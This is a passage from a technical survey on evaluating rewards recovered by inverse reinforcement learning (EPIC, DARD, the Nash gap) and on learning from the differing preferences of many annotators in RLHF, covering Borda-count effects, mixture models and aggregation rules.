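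EPIC has a different practical problem because it needs rewards for moves that may be impossible. A 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 moves. A neural network's outputs for the rest are unreliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposed a distance called DARD that relies on more realistic transitions. In the random environments, DARD predicted the loss about as well as EPIC, with a correlation of 0.78.

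Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, found that EPIC and DARD are both sensitive to missing transitions. Their alternative, SRRD, compensates by adding further averages to the standard form. In their tests, it was better at recognising that two inferred rewards came from the same agent. They also object that STARC's value functions can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid.

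### Training a new agent

If a reward captures what the demonstrator wanted, an agent trained on it from scratch should do well under the true reward. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze with a wall between the start and the goal, then moved the wall. They compared rewards from four learning methods and a deliberately misleading reward called Mirage. Mirage equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Returns closer to zero are better.

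| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | New agent, same maze | New agent, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | n/a | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.026 | n/a | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.057 | n/a | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.404 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.894 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
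| Mirage | 0.397 | n/a | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Adversarial IRL trained policies alongside its rewards, and these policies were nearly as good as an agent with the true reward. But new agents trained on the same rewards failed. Anyone who looked only at the first result would have concluded that the method had found a good reward.

The distances in the table come from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. When Gleave and colleagues used random behaviour alone, Mirage's distance was 0.017, which made it look better than every learned reward. With expert behaviour alone, it was 0.00005. As in the smaller four-state example, the distance revealed the problem only when the data included the misleading spot.

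When a new agent trained on the recovered reward fails, the reward may be wrong, or the training may have failed. A simple control is to train another agent on the true reward with the same settings. Success doesn't prove that the reward is right either. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent goes to A and passes the test, and the mistake appears only when A is unavailable and the agent chooses C over B.

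### Changing the environment or the other agents

The strongest test therefore makes a change under which the plausible rewards predict different behaviour, then checks whether the recovered reward predicts what the demonstrator does. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. Both lead to the same route when every move succeeds, but if the agent may slip, one of them makes it worth accepting a small penalty to walk further from the edge.

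If a recovered reward works in one new environment, that is evidence it will work in others only as far as the rank condition for transfer allows. In a game, the analyst can also test the reward by replacing the other agents, as Fu and colleagues did when they put weaker bidders into their auction.

### The Nash gap

Tests for interacting agents also need a measure of success that allows for their reactions. The usual single-agent measure is the *value gap*, the difference between the experts' returns and those of the predicted policies $\pi$, for whichever agent loses most. The *Nash gap* is the most that any agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

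$$\text{NashGap}(\pi)=\max_i\Big(\max_{\pi_i'}V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)\Big).$$

The values $V_i$ use the true rewards, and the Nash gap is zero exactly when $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the experts at the merge each go 10% of the time and earn −0.1 on average. A learned reward leads to the prediction that both drivers always yield and earn 0, which is better than the experts as measured by the value gap. But either driver could gain 1 by going, so the Nash gap is 1 and drivers with the true rewards would not both always yield.

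The reverse can happen too. In the stag hunt, a prediction that both hunters hunt hare has a Nash gap of zero, though each earns 1 instead of 3. Researchers should therefore report both numbers.

Freihaut and Ramponi propose the Nash gap as the standard for judging rewards recovered from games, and bound it by the errors in the rewards and the dynamics. The bound weights each error by how often the agents reach the situation where it occurs, both when everyone follows the predicted policies and when one agent departs from them. An error in a situation that arises only after a departure can therefore add a lot to the bound. For a leader whose followers will adapt, Stackelberg sub-optimality is a better measure than the Nash gap.

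### Value is easy, regret is hard

A learner that perfectly copies everything the experts did can still have a large Nash gap. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a mediator who recommends actions to a group, like a navigation app directing drivers. The paper compares the learner's regret with the expert's, where regret means the most that any agent could gain by departing from the mediator's recommendations.

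Their example is a game of $H$ steps in which two agents share the same reward:

1. At the start, the expert recommends action 1 to both agents. They follow a path that earns nothing.
2. If the first agent takes action 2 instead, they reach a side state that never appears in the demonstrations.
3. From the side state, a path worth 1 per step opens if the first agent takes action 2 and the second takes action 1.
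4. In the side state, the expert would recommend action 3 to both, so the first agent cannot open the path alone. The learner has no data there and recommends action 1 to both.

The learner's recommendations match the expert's in every state the demonstrations visit, so the value gap is zero for every possible reward. No agent can gain by deviating from the expert's recommendations, but under the learner's, the first agent can earn $H-2$ by taking action 2 twice. With $H=100$ steps, the regret is 98, and more demonstrations would not reduce it.

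With one agent, the two measures are the same, because regret is the best achievable return minus the agent's own, and the best achievable return is the same whether the agent follows the expert's policy or the learner's. In a game, however, what an agent can gain by deviating from its policy depends on what the other agents would do next.

Tang and colleagues show that if the expert visits every state at least a share $\beta$ of the time, the regret gap of both imitation and IRL is at most on the order of $\epsilon uH/\beta$, where $\epsilon$ is the training error and $u$ bounds the loss from a single departure. A state that takes up one step in a thousand can therefore multiply the effect of an error by 1,000. They give two ways to remove the $1/\beta$ factor, which are to reweight the demonstrations or to ask the expert what to do after each possible departure. With drivers, the second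 method could mean asking what they would do if the other car failed to yield.

### Later bounds

Both of those algorithms try every possible departure, and the number of departures grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) avoid this search and work out how many demonstrations are needed in two-player zero-sum games. For plain imitation, the Nash gap is at most proportional to $C/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $C$ compares how often states occur after one player switches to its best response with how often they occur in the demonstrations. If a best response leads to a state the experts never visit, $C$ is infinite. Freihaut and colleagues prove that every method that relies on demonstrations alone then fails in some game, even with unlimited data and known dynamics.

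Asking the experts questions removes the dependence on $C$ but can take a very large number of questions. One of their algorithms needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ questions for a Nash gap of $\epsilon$, as well as a way to compute best responses. The other does not need best responses but takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^8$ questions, so halving the gap can require 256 times as many. When only recordings are available, *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) describes a lower bound proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so no method can improve on plain imitation's rate.

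*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that a learner recovers the experts' equilibrium exactly if the experts visit every state and the learner matches how often they take each joint action in each state. Matching only how often they visit each state is not enough, because different actions can produce the same visits and very different rewards. If each expert's policy is best whatever the others do, the Nash gap is at most of order $N\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ for $N$ agents. Few games in which IRL is interesting have this property, and the merge and the stag hunt do not.

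### Reporting results for several tasks

An average over tasks can hide the people a method serves worst. Rewards for different people have no common scale, so the analyst should first express each loss as a share of what was at stake:

$$L_i=\frac{\max_\pi J_i(\pi)-J_i(\hat\pi_i)}{\max_\pi J_i(\pi)-\min_\pi J_i(\pi)},$$

where $J_i$ is the true return for task $i$ and $\hat\pi_i$ is the policy that is best under its learned reward. If 90 commuters lose 1% and ten lose 60%, the average is 6.9%, which describes nobody. Merging the data in Gleave and Habryka's grid, for example, worked for A+B but not for A or B.

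Analysts should therefore report the worst task's loss alongside the average. With hundreds of tasks, the worst score is partly bad luck, so it also helps to report the loss that 95% of tasks stay below. Repeating the training several times is useful too, provided the analyst reports every run. Gleave and Habryka's main charts show the best of five runs. A method that works one time in five would succeed at least once in five runs 67% of the time.

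The results should also show how the loss changes with the number of demonstrations per task. This matters most after pooling, because pooling is least accurate for unusual people with short records. A good test is to hide most of one person's long record and compare the reward fitted to the remainder with the reward fitted to the whole record.

Finally, each reward needs its own measure of uncertainty. A common method is to resample a person's demonstrations, refit the reward each time and report the spread, but this measures only the uncertainty from a limited sample. In the four-state example, every refit would extrapolate the same trend and give the last state a reward of 3, so the spread would be zero for the only value the data don't constrain. The analyst should instead look for different rewards that fit the demonstrations about equally well and report how much their predictions differ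 in the intended environment.

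## Learning the preferences of many people

Chatbot developers learn rewards from many people at once, mostly from their opinions of answers rather than recordings of their behaviour. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a neural network to give answers scores that explain these choices, then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The usual model of the choice, called *Bradley–Terry*, is the soft-optimal rule for two options, with temperature $\lambda$.

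Each comparison is a single decision with no later consequences, so potential shaping can only add the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons identify only differences in reward.

The standard method fits one reward function to all the annotators' choices, which treats every disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. If the annotators want different things, the data contain several tasks, but the reward model usually has no information about who made each choice.

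### What anonymous comparisons cannot show

Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The annotators split 50/50 on every pair, as they would if nobody cared which answer they got. A Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three answers the same reward in both cases, and more comparisons of the same kind will not tell the cases apart. The difference matters because a chatbot can give any of the answers if people are indifferent, but if they are split, it could ask each user which kind of answer she prefers.

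Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add another explanation for a 50/50 split: people would rather not choose, but the form requires them to. They show that the three cases can be separated by asking the same person twice and letting people abstain.

| Annotators | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with herself | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer C | 50% | 0% | 0% |
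| Everyone answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone would rather not choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In general, the first rate minus the second equals half the variance between people's average answers, counting A as 1 and C as −1. This holds only if each person's second answer is independent of their first. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firm preference even if she guessed.

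Longer rankings also help. If annotators rank all three answers, the split population produces only two orders, while indifferent people produce all six equally often. Asking only for the best of the three is enough here, because nobody in the split population picks B. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices cannot reveal how the rewards of different answers correlate when rewards follow a normal distribution across choices, so it uses best-of-three choices. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) also argues that developers need three-way preferences when annotators differ.

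Rankings of three answers are not always enough to tell two populations apart. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers. In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Rankings of any three answers have the same frequencies in both populations. These rankings show that people split over A and B and over C and D, but not whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Rankings of all four answers would show this, and so would comparisons of A with B and C with D that the developer knows came from the same person.

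Li and colleagues also state a general limit, adapted from earlier work on voting. It concerns the *Plackett–Luce* model, in which a person makes a soft-optimal choice of the best answer, then of the best among the rest, and so on. A mixture of $k$ such groups is not identifiable from rankings of $m$ answers when

$$m\le 2k-1.$$

With two groups, each ranking must therefore include at least four answers, and with three groups, at least six. Shorter rankings can separate some pairs of populations, such as the split and indifferent ones above, but not others. In a simulation with three or four groups, a mixture fitted to pairwise comparisons sorted annotators into groups no better than chance.

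Their method, MoPLEx, lengthens each ranking by having a language model write extra answers and placing them last, then fits the groups by expectation-maximisation. They tested it on UltraFeedback, where the groups were four criteria for judging answers, such as honesty and helpfulness, and on Persona, where the groups were 12 demographic profiles. "Sorting" below is the percentage of rankings put in the right group, and "prediction" is the percentage of pairs ordered correctly.

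| | UltraFeedback, sorting | UltraFeedback, prediction | Persona, sorting | Persona, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | n/a | 63.3 | n/a | 57.7 |
| Best mixture for pairwise comparisons | 27.2 | 60.6 | 19.6 | 53.2 |
| MoPLEx | 70.9 | 75.0 | 57.1 | 76.4 |

On UltraFeedback, the pairwise mixtures sorted rankings into the four groups about as well as guessing, which would get about 25% right. MoPLEx's prediction score on the same data fell from 75.0 to 65.5 when it used only one group, and to 70.7 when it left out the extra answers.

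The extra answers cannot have added information about the annotators, because no annotator saw them. The proof that they make the groups identifiable assumes that they sometimes rank above the original answers, but the algorithm always puts them last. The gain must therefore come from how the extra answers affect the fitting. A language model also scores every prompt with the same network. This links rankings that the theorem treats separately, and may explain why sorting worked at all with 12 groups and two answers per prompt.

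### What a single reward does with disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. They prove that when there is hidden context, a single Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the share of comparisons an answer wins against randomly chosen alternatives.

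For example, suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it wins 70% overall. The single reward therefore puts B first, although a majority prefers A to B. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have come first.

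The result also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose the 40% actually rank the answers B, A, C. If they report that ranking, A wins 80% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. If they instead claim to like A least, A's share falls to 60% and B, their favourite, ranks first.

Borda count can also favour answers that nobody likes much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common kinds of reader:

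| | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but the fitted reward puts it first.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often the choice of comparisons matters. They inferred rewards from responses to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and computed the Borda counts that different mixes of comparisons would produce. Changing the mix could change the order of the options in 306 questions and the top option in 136. On a question about how likely people were to consider an electric car, an even mix of comparisons ranked "not too likely" first, though it was no political group's first choice. Ranking by average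 reward put "not at all likely" first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single fitted reward still generally ranks answers by their average reward if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Fitting a single reward fails when one group cares much more than the rest about particular answers. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns not to mention a grant for low-income students, because most of its users have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying.

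Their experiment used a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which instruction applied. They then tested the model on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
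|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single reward | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single reward | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer. Results improved when each answer was judged by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that are very bad in some context. Predicting a range did not help by itself. The hidden context was a difference in instructions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people with different values.

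*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that a separate range for each answer ignores that the same annotator judges many answers. If some annotators rank three answers A, B, C and others rank them C, B, A, such a model can learn that opinions of A and C vary widely, but not that the people who dislike A are the ones who like C. A developer would therefore not know that offering both A and C pleases everyone.

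### Groups, shared components and routers

A developer who knows who made each choice can learn more than one reward. The simplest approach sorts people into groups and fits a reward to each group, using the same mixture methods that sort unlabelled demonstrations. A new user then only has to answer enough questions to identify her group. If there are two groups, and one picks a certain kind of answer 73% of the time while the other picks it 27% of the time, about ten answers are usually enough to be 99% sure which group she belongs to.

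People within a group still differ, so other methods make each personal reward a weighted sum of $K$ shared components, much like the low-rank model of commuters. For a new user, only the $K$ weights must be learned. If $\lambda=1$ and each question compares two responses that differ by one unit in a single component, the estimate of that component's weight has a standard error of at least $2/\sqrt n$ after $n$ comparisons, so reducing the error to 0.5 takes at least 16 comparisons per component. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, instead infer a hidden variable for each user and give it to the reward model as an input, as PEMIRL does with its context variable.

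Most users provide very little data. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) notes that an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is fewer than three votes per user on average, so a reward function learned for one user would come mostly from other people's data.

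Choosing the questions well reduces the number needed. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) first uses adversarial IRL to learn one reward from each expert's demonstrations, and these rewards serve as the components. A person then compares pairs of trajectories, and the algorithm chooses the pair whose answer should rule out the largest number of remaining possible weights. In a small simulated building, an agent could stand by a fire extinguisher, for which it had a known reward, or rescue six lost people, which it had learned to value from 50 demonstrations. After 10 answers the agent reliably rescued everyone, and after 25 it also balanced the two goals as the respondent wanted. The respondent was a program that always gave the correct answer, and there were only two components to weigh, so real people would probably need more questions.

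Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, use several reward networks, called experts, and a *router* that sets each one's weight. They trained this model on comparisons of simulated robot movements. On six walking and running tasks with comparisons from 100 annotators, robots trained on the resulting reward scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 when the same design had one expert. On five manipulation tasks with ten annotators, the success rate rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%. When they varied the number of annotators on the walking and running tasks but not the number of comparisons, the advantage over one expert was negligible with ten annotators and large with 100. This suggests that much of the gain depends on disagreement among annotators and not just on the larger network.

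However, PrefMoE's router receives only the trajectory, not the annotator's identity, so the model makes the same prediction for two people even when they disagree about a pair of trajectories. It therefore learns one more flexible reward rather than a reward for each person. Its scores measure how well the robots did the task, not whether the annotators were satisfied.

### Adding up rewards without a common scale

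When everyone has to share one outcome, someone must combine their rewards. Suppose 60% of people value A over B by 1, and 40% value B over A by 10. If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins. If we average the rewards, A's average minus B's is $0.6\times1-0.4\times10=-3.4$, so B wins.

The randomness in people's choices reveals some of this difference in strength, but unreliably. If everyone is soft-optimal with $\lambda=0.5$, the 60% pick A 88% of the time and the others almost never do, so A wins 53% of all comparisons. With $\lambda=1$, the 60% pick A less consistently, and A wins only 44%. A single reward fitted to all the comparisons therefore favours A in the first case and B in the second, although nobody's reward has changed.

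Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of choice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can cost. They scale everyone's rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and define *distortion* as the best possible average reward divided by the average reward a method achieves, in the worst case. Let $\beta=1/\lambda$. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

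$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

With $\beta=5$, someone picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 more than 99% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. So for any method, there is some population in which it achieves at most 40% of the best average reward. RLHF can do much worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the chatbot has to stay close to its original behaviour, as it usually does in practice. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time, and its distortion stays close to the lower bound. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

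#### Asking the same person again

Repeated answers from the same person reveal how strong her preference is. Aiyer and Shao ask each person to make the same comparison $d$ times. If she picks A $W$ times, one of their methods estimates her reward difference as

$$\lambda\,(H_W-H_{d-W}),\qquad H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k,\quad H_0=0,$$

and averages the estimates over people. This estimate has a small bias that shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, so the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two options' average rewards. They prove that no method can improve on this growth rate.

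In the example with $\lambda=0.5$, the average estimate favours A when each person gives seven answers or fewer, and narrowly favours B when each gives eight. So many answers are needed because very strong preferences are hard to measure. The 40% choose B every time, so after eight answers the method estimates their preference at 1.4 instead of 10.

Shirali and colleagues describe another approach, in which one person of each type answers every question and the developer keeps only the unanimous results. The log-odds that everyone picks A rather than everyone picking B are the sum of the individual log-odds, so these results follow the average reward. But unanimous results can be rare. With three people from the larger group and two from the smaller, all five agree about once in 590 questions, nearly always on B. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that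 trains the chatbot directly on such data, without fitting separate rewards, must ignore every disagreement to find the best policy.

#### Equal noise

Both methods assume that everyone is equally noisy. From repeated choices, we can infer only a person's reward difference divided by her temperature. In the example, this ratio is 2 for the larger group and −20 for the smaller. If both groups have a temperature of 0.5, the reward differences are 1 and −10. If the smaller group is more consistent, with a temperature of 0.05, the differences are 1 and −1, and the average reward is higher for A. We cannot distinguish these cases from any record of choices, so how much each person counts depends on an assumption about her noise.

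Any other common scale needs an assumption too. If we scale each person's reward to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, A wins again. MORAL divides each expert's reward by the total earned by a policy that imitates that expert. This total depends on a constant that behaviour does not determine. For example, if the policy earns 10 over 75 steps, adding 1 to every step raises the total to 85, and the expert's preferences then count for about an eighth as much until the weights adjust.

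Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons have the same problem when a model predicts an average and a spread for each answer, because doubling every average and spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They solve this by adding two labels per answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If 84% of judgements put an answer above a threshold of 0 and 50% put it above a threshold of 1, its average reward and standard deviation are both 1. In their experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. With human judges, the thresholds would put people on a common scale only if everyone meant the same thing by "good".

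### Learning from like-minded teachers

Combining demonstrations is easier when people mostly agree. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that each teacher's reward weights equal a shared set plus random noise, and that she acts optimally for her own weights. They take the shared weights as the goal and justify this with an analogy from John Rawls, who compared people's moral judgements to speech that follows a common grammar imperfectly.

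Under this assumption, running ordinary IRL on all the demonstrations together makes sense. Methods that match feature totals, such as maximum-entropy IRL, do almost as well under the shared reward as copying a teacher picked at random. Copying a random teacher is close to optimal when the noise is small, though the gap from optimal can grow in proportion to the number of features.

More data may not close the gap. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a case with three actions, each of which is best for exactly a third of the teachers. The best action under the shared reward is a compromise between two features. But a different shared reward, for which another action is the compromise, produces the same split. Even with infinitely many teachers, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than copying a teacher at random.

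The method helps little when people want opposite things, because the shared weights may then match nobody's preferences, as can happen with the shared mean in pooling.

### Demonstrations or comparisons

Demonstrations are useful because people's actions have consequences for them. Someone can falsely claim to prefer the slower train without losing anything, but she loses time if she takes it. People can therefore lose less by lying about a ranking than by acting out a false preference, although the follower who misled a leader shows that acting one out can also benefit them. Demonstrations also record long sequences of decisions in real situations, which an annotator comparing two short texts never faces.

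Liu, Shi and Sun point out that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, particularly for qualities like tone or harmlessness that have no single correct example. Comparisons can also cover options that nobody would demonstrate, such as a dangerous shortcut, and developers can ask many people the same question. In the three-action case, comparisons would show how teachers rank the actions they did not choose.

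Comparisons, like demonstrations, contain mistakes. An annotator may prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident. A method can use both, as MORAL does, by learning the possible goals from demonstrations and how to trade them off from comparisons. The trade-off then depends on who makes the comparisons.

### Choosing how much each person counts

Many people object that how to combine preferences is a political question, which better estimation cannot settle. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences implicitly sets a rule for collective decisions. A developer who fits a single reward to many people's preferences is using a voting rule close to Borda count, even if unintentionally.

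Shirali and colleagues prove that a weighted average is essentially the only rule for combining people's rewards whose result does not depend on the constants that comparisons leave undetermined. For example, a rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off person fails this test, because adding 5 to all her rewards may make someone else the worst off. The proof concerns what can be learned from comparisons and does not show that averages are fair. A society that wants to protect its worst-off members could collect other evidence about how well off people are.

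Shirali and colleagues also call the choice of rule "inherently a social and policy question" and note that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that an average can let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, which is the opposite of the problem in their college-admissions example.

A developer can avoid weighting people's preferences by ruling out only the options that are worse than another option for some people and better for nobody, which is the aim of *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. This rule is hard to object to, but it often leaves most of the decision open. If some annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the rest rank them C, B, A, the rule excludes none of the three.

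Personal rewards avoid the problem only where people can have different outcomes. A chatbot can write long summaries for one user and short ones for another, but a railway has to run one timetable for its passengers. Shirali and colleagues add that a developer may want the same standards of truth and safety for every user, even when some would prefer something else.
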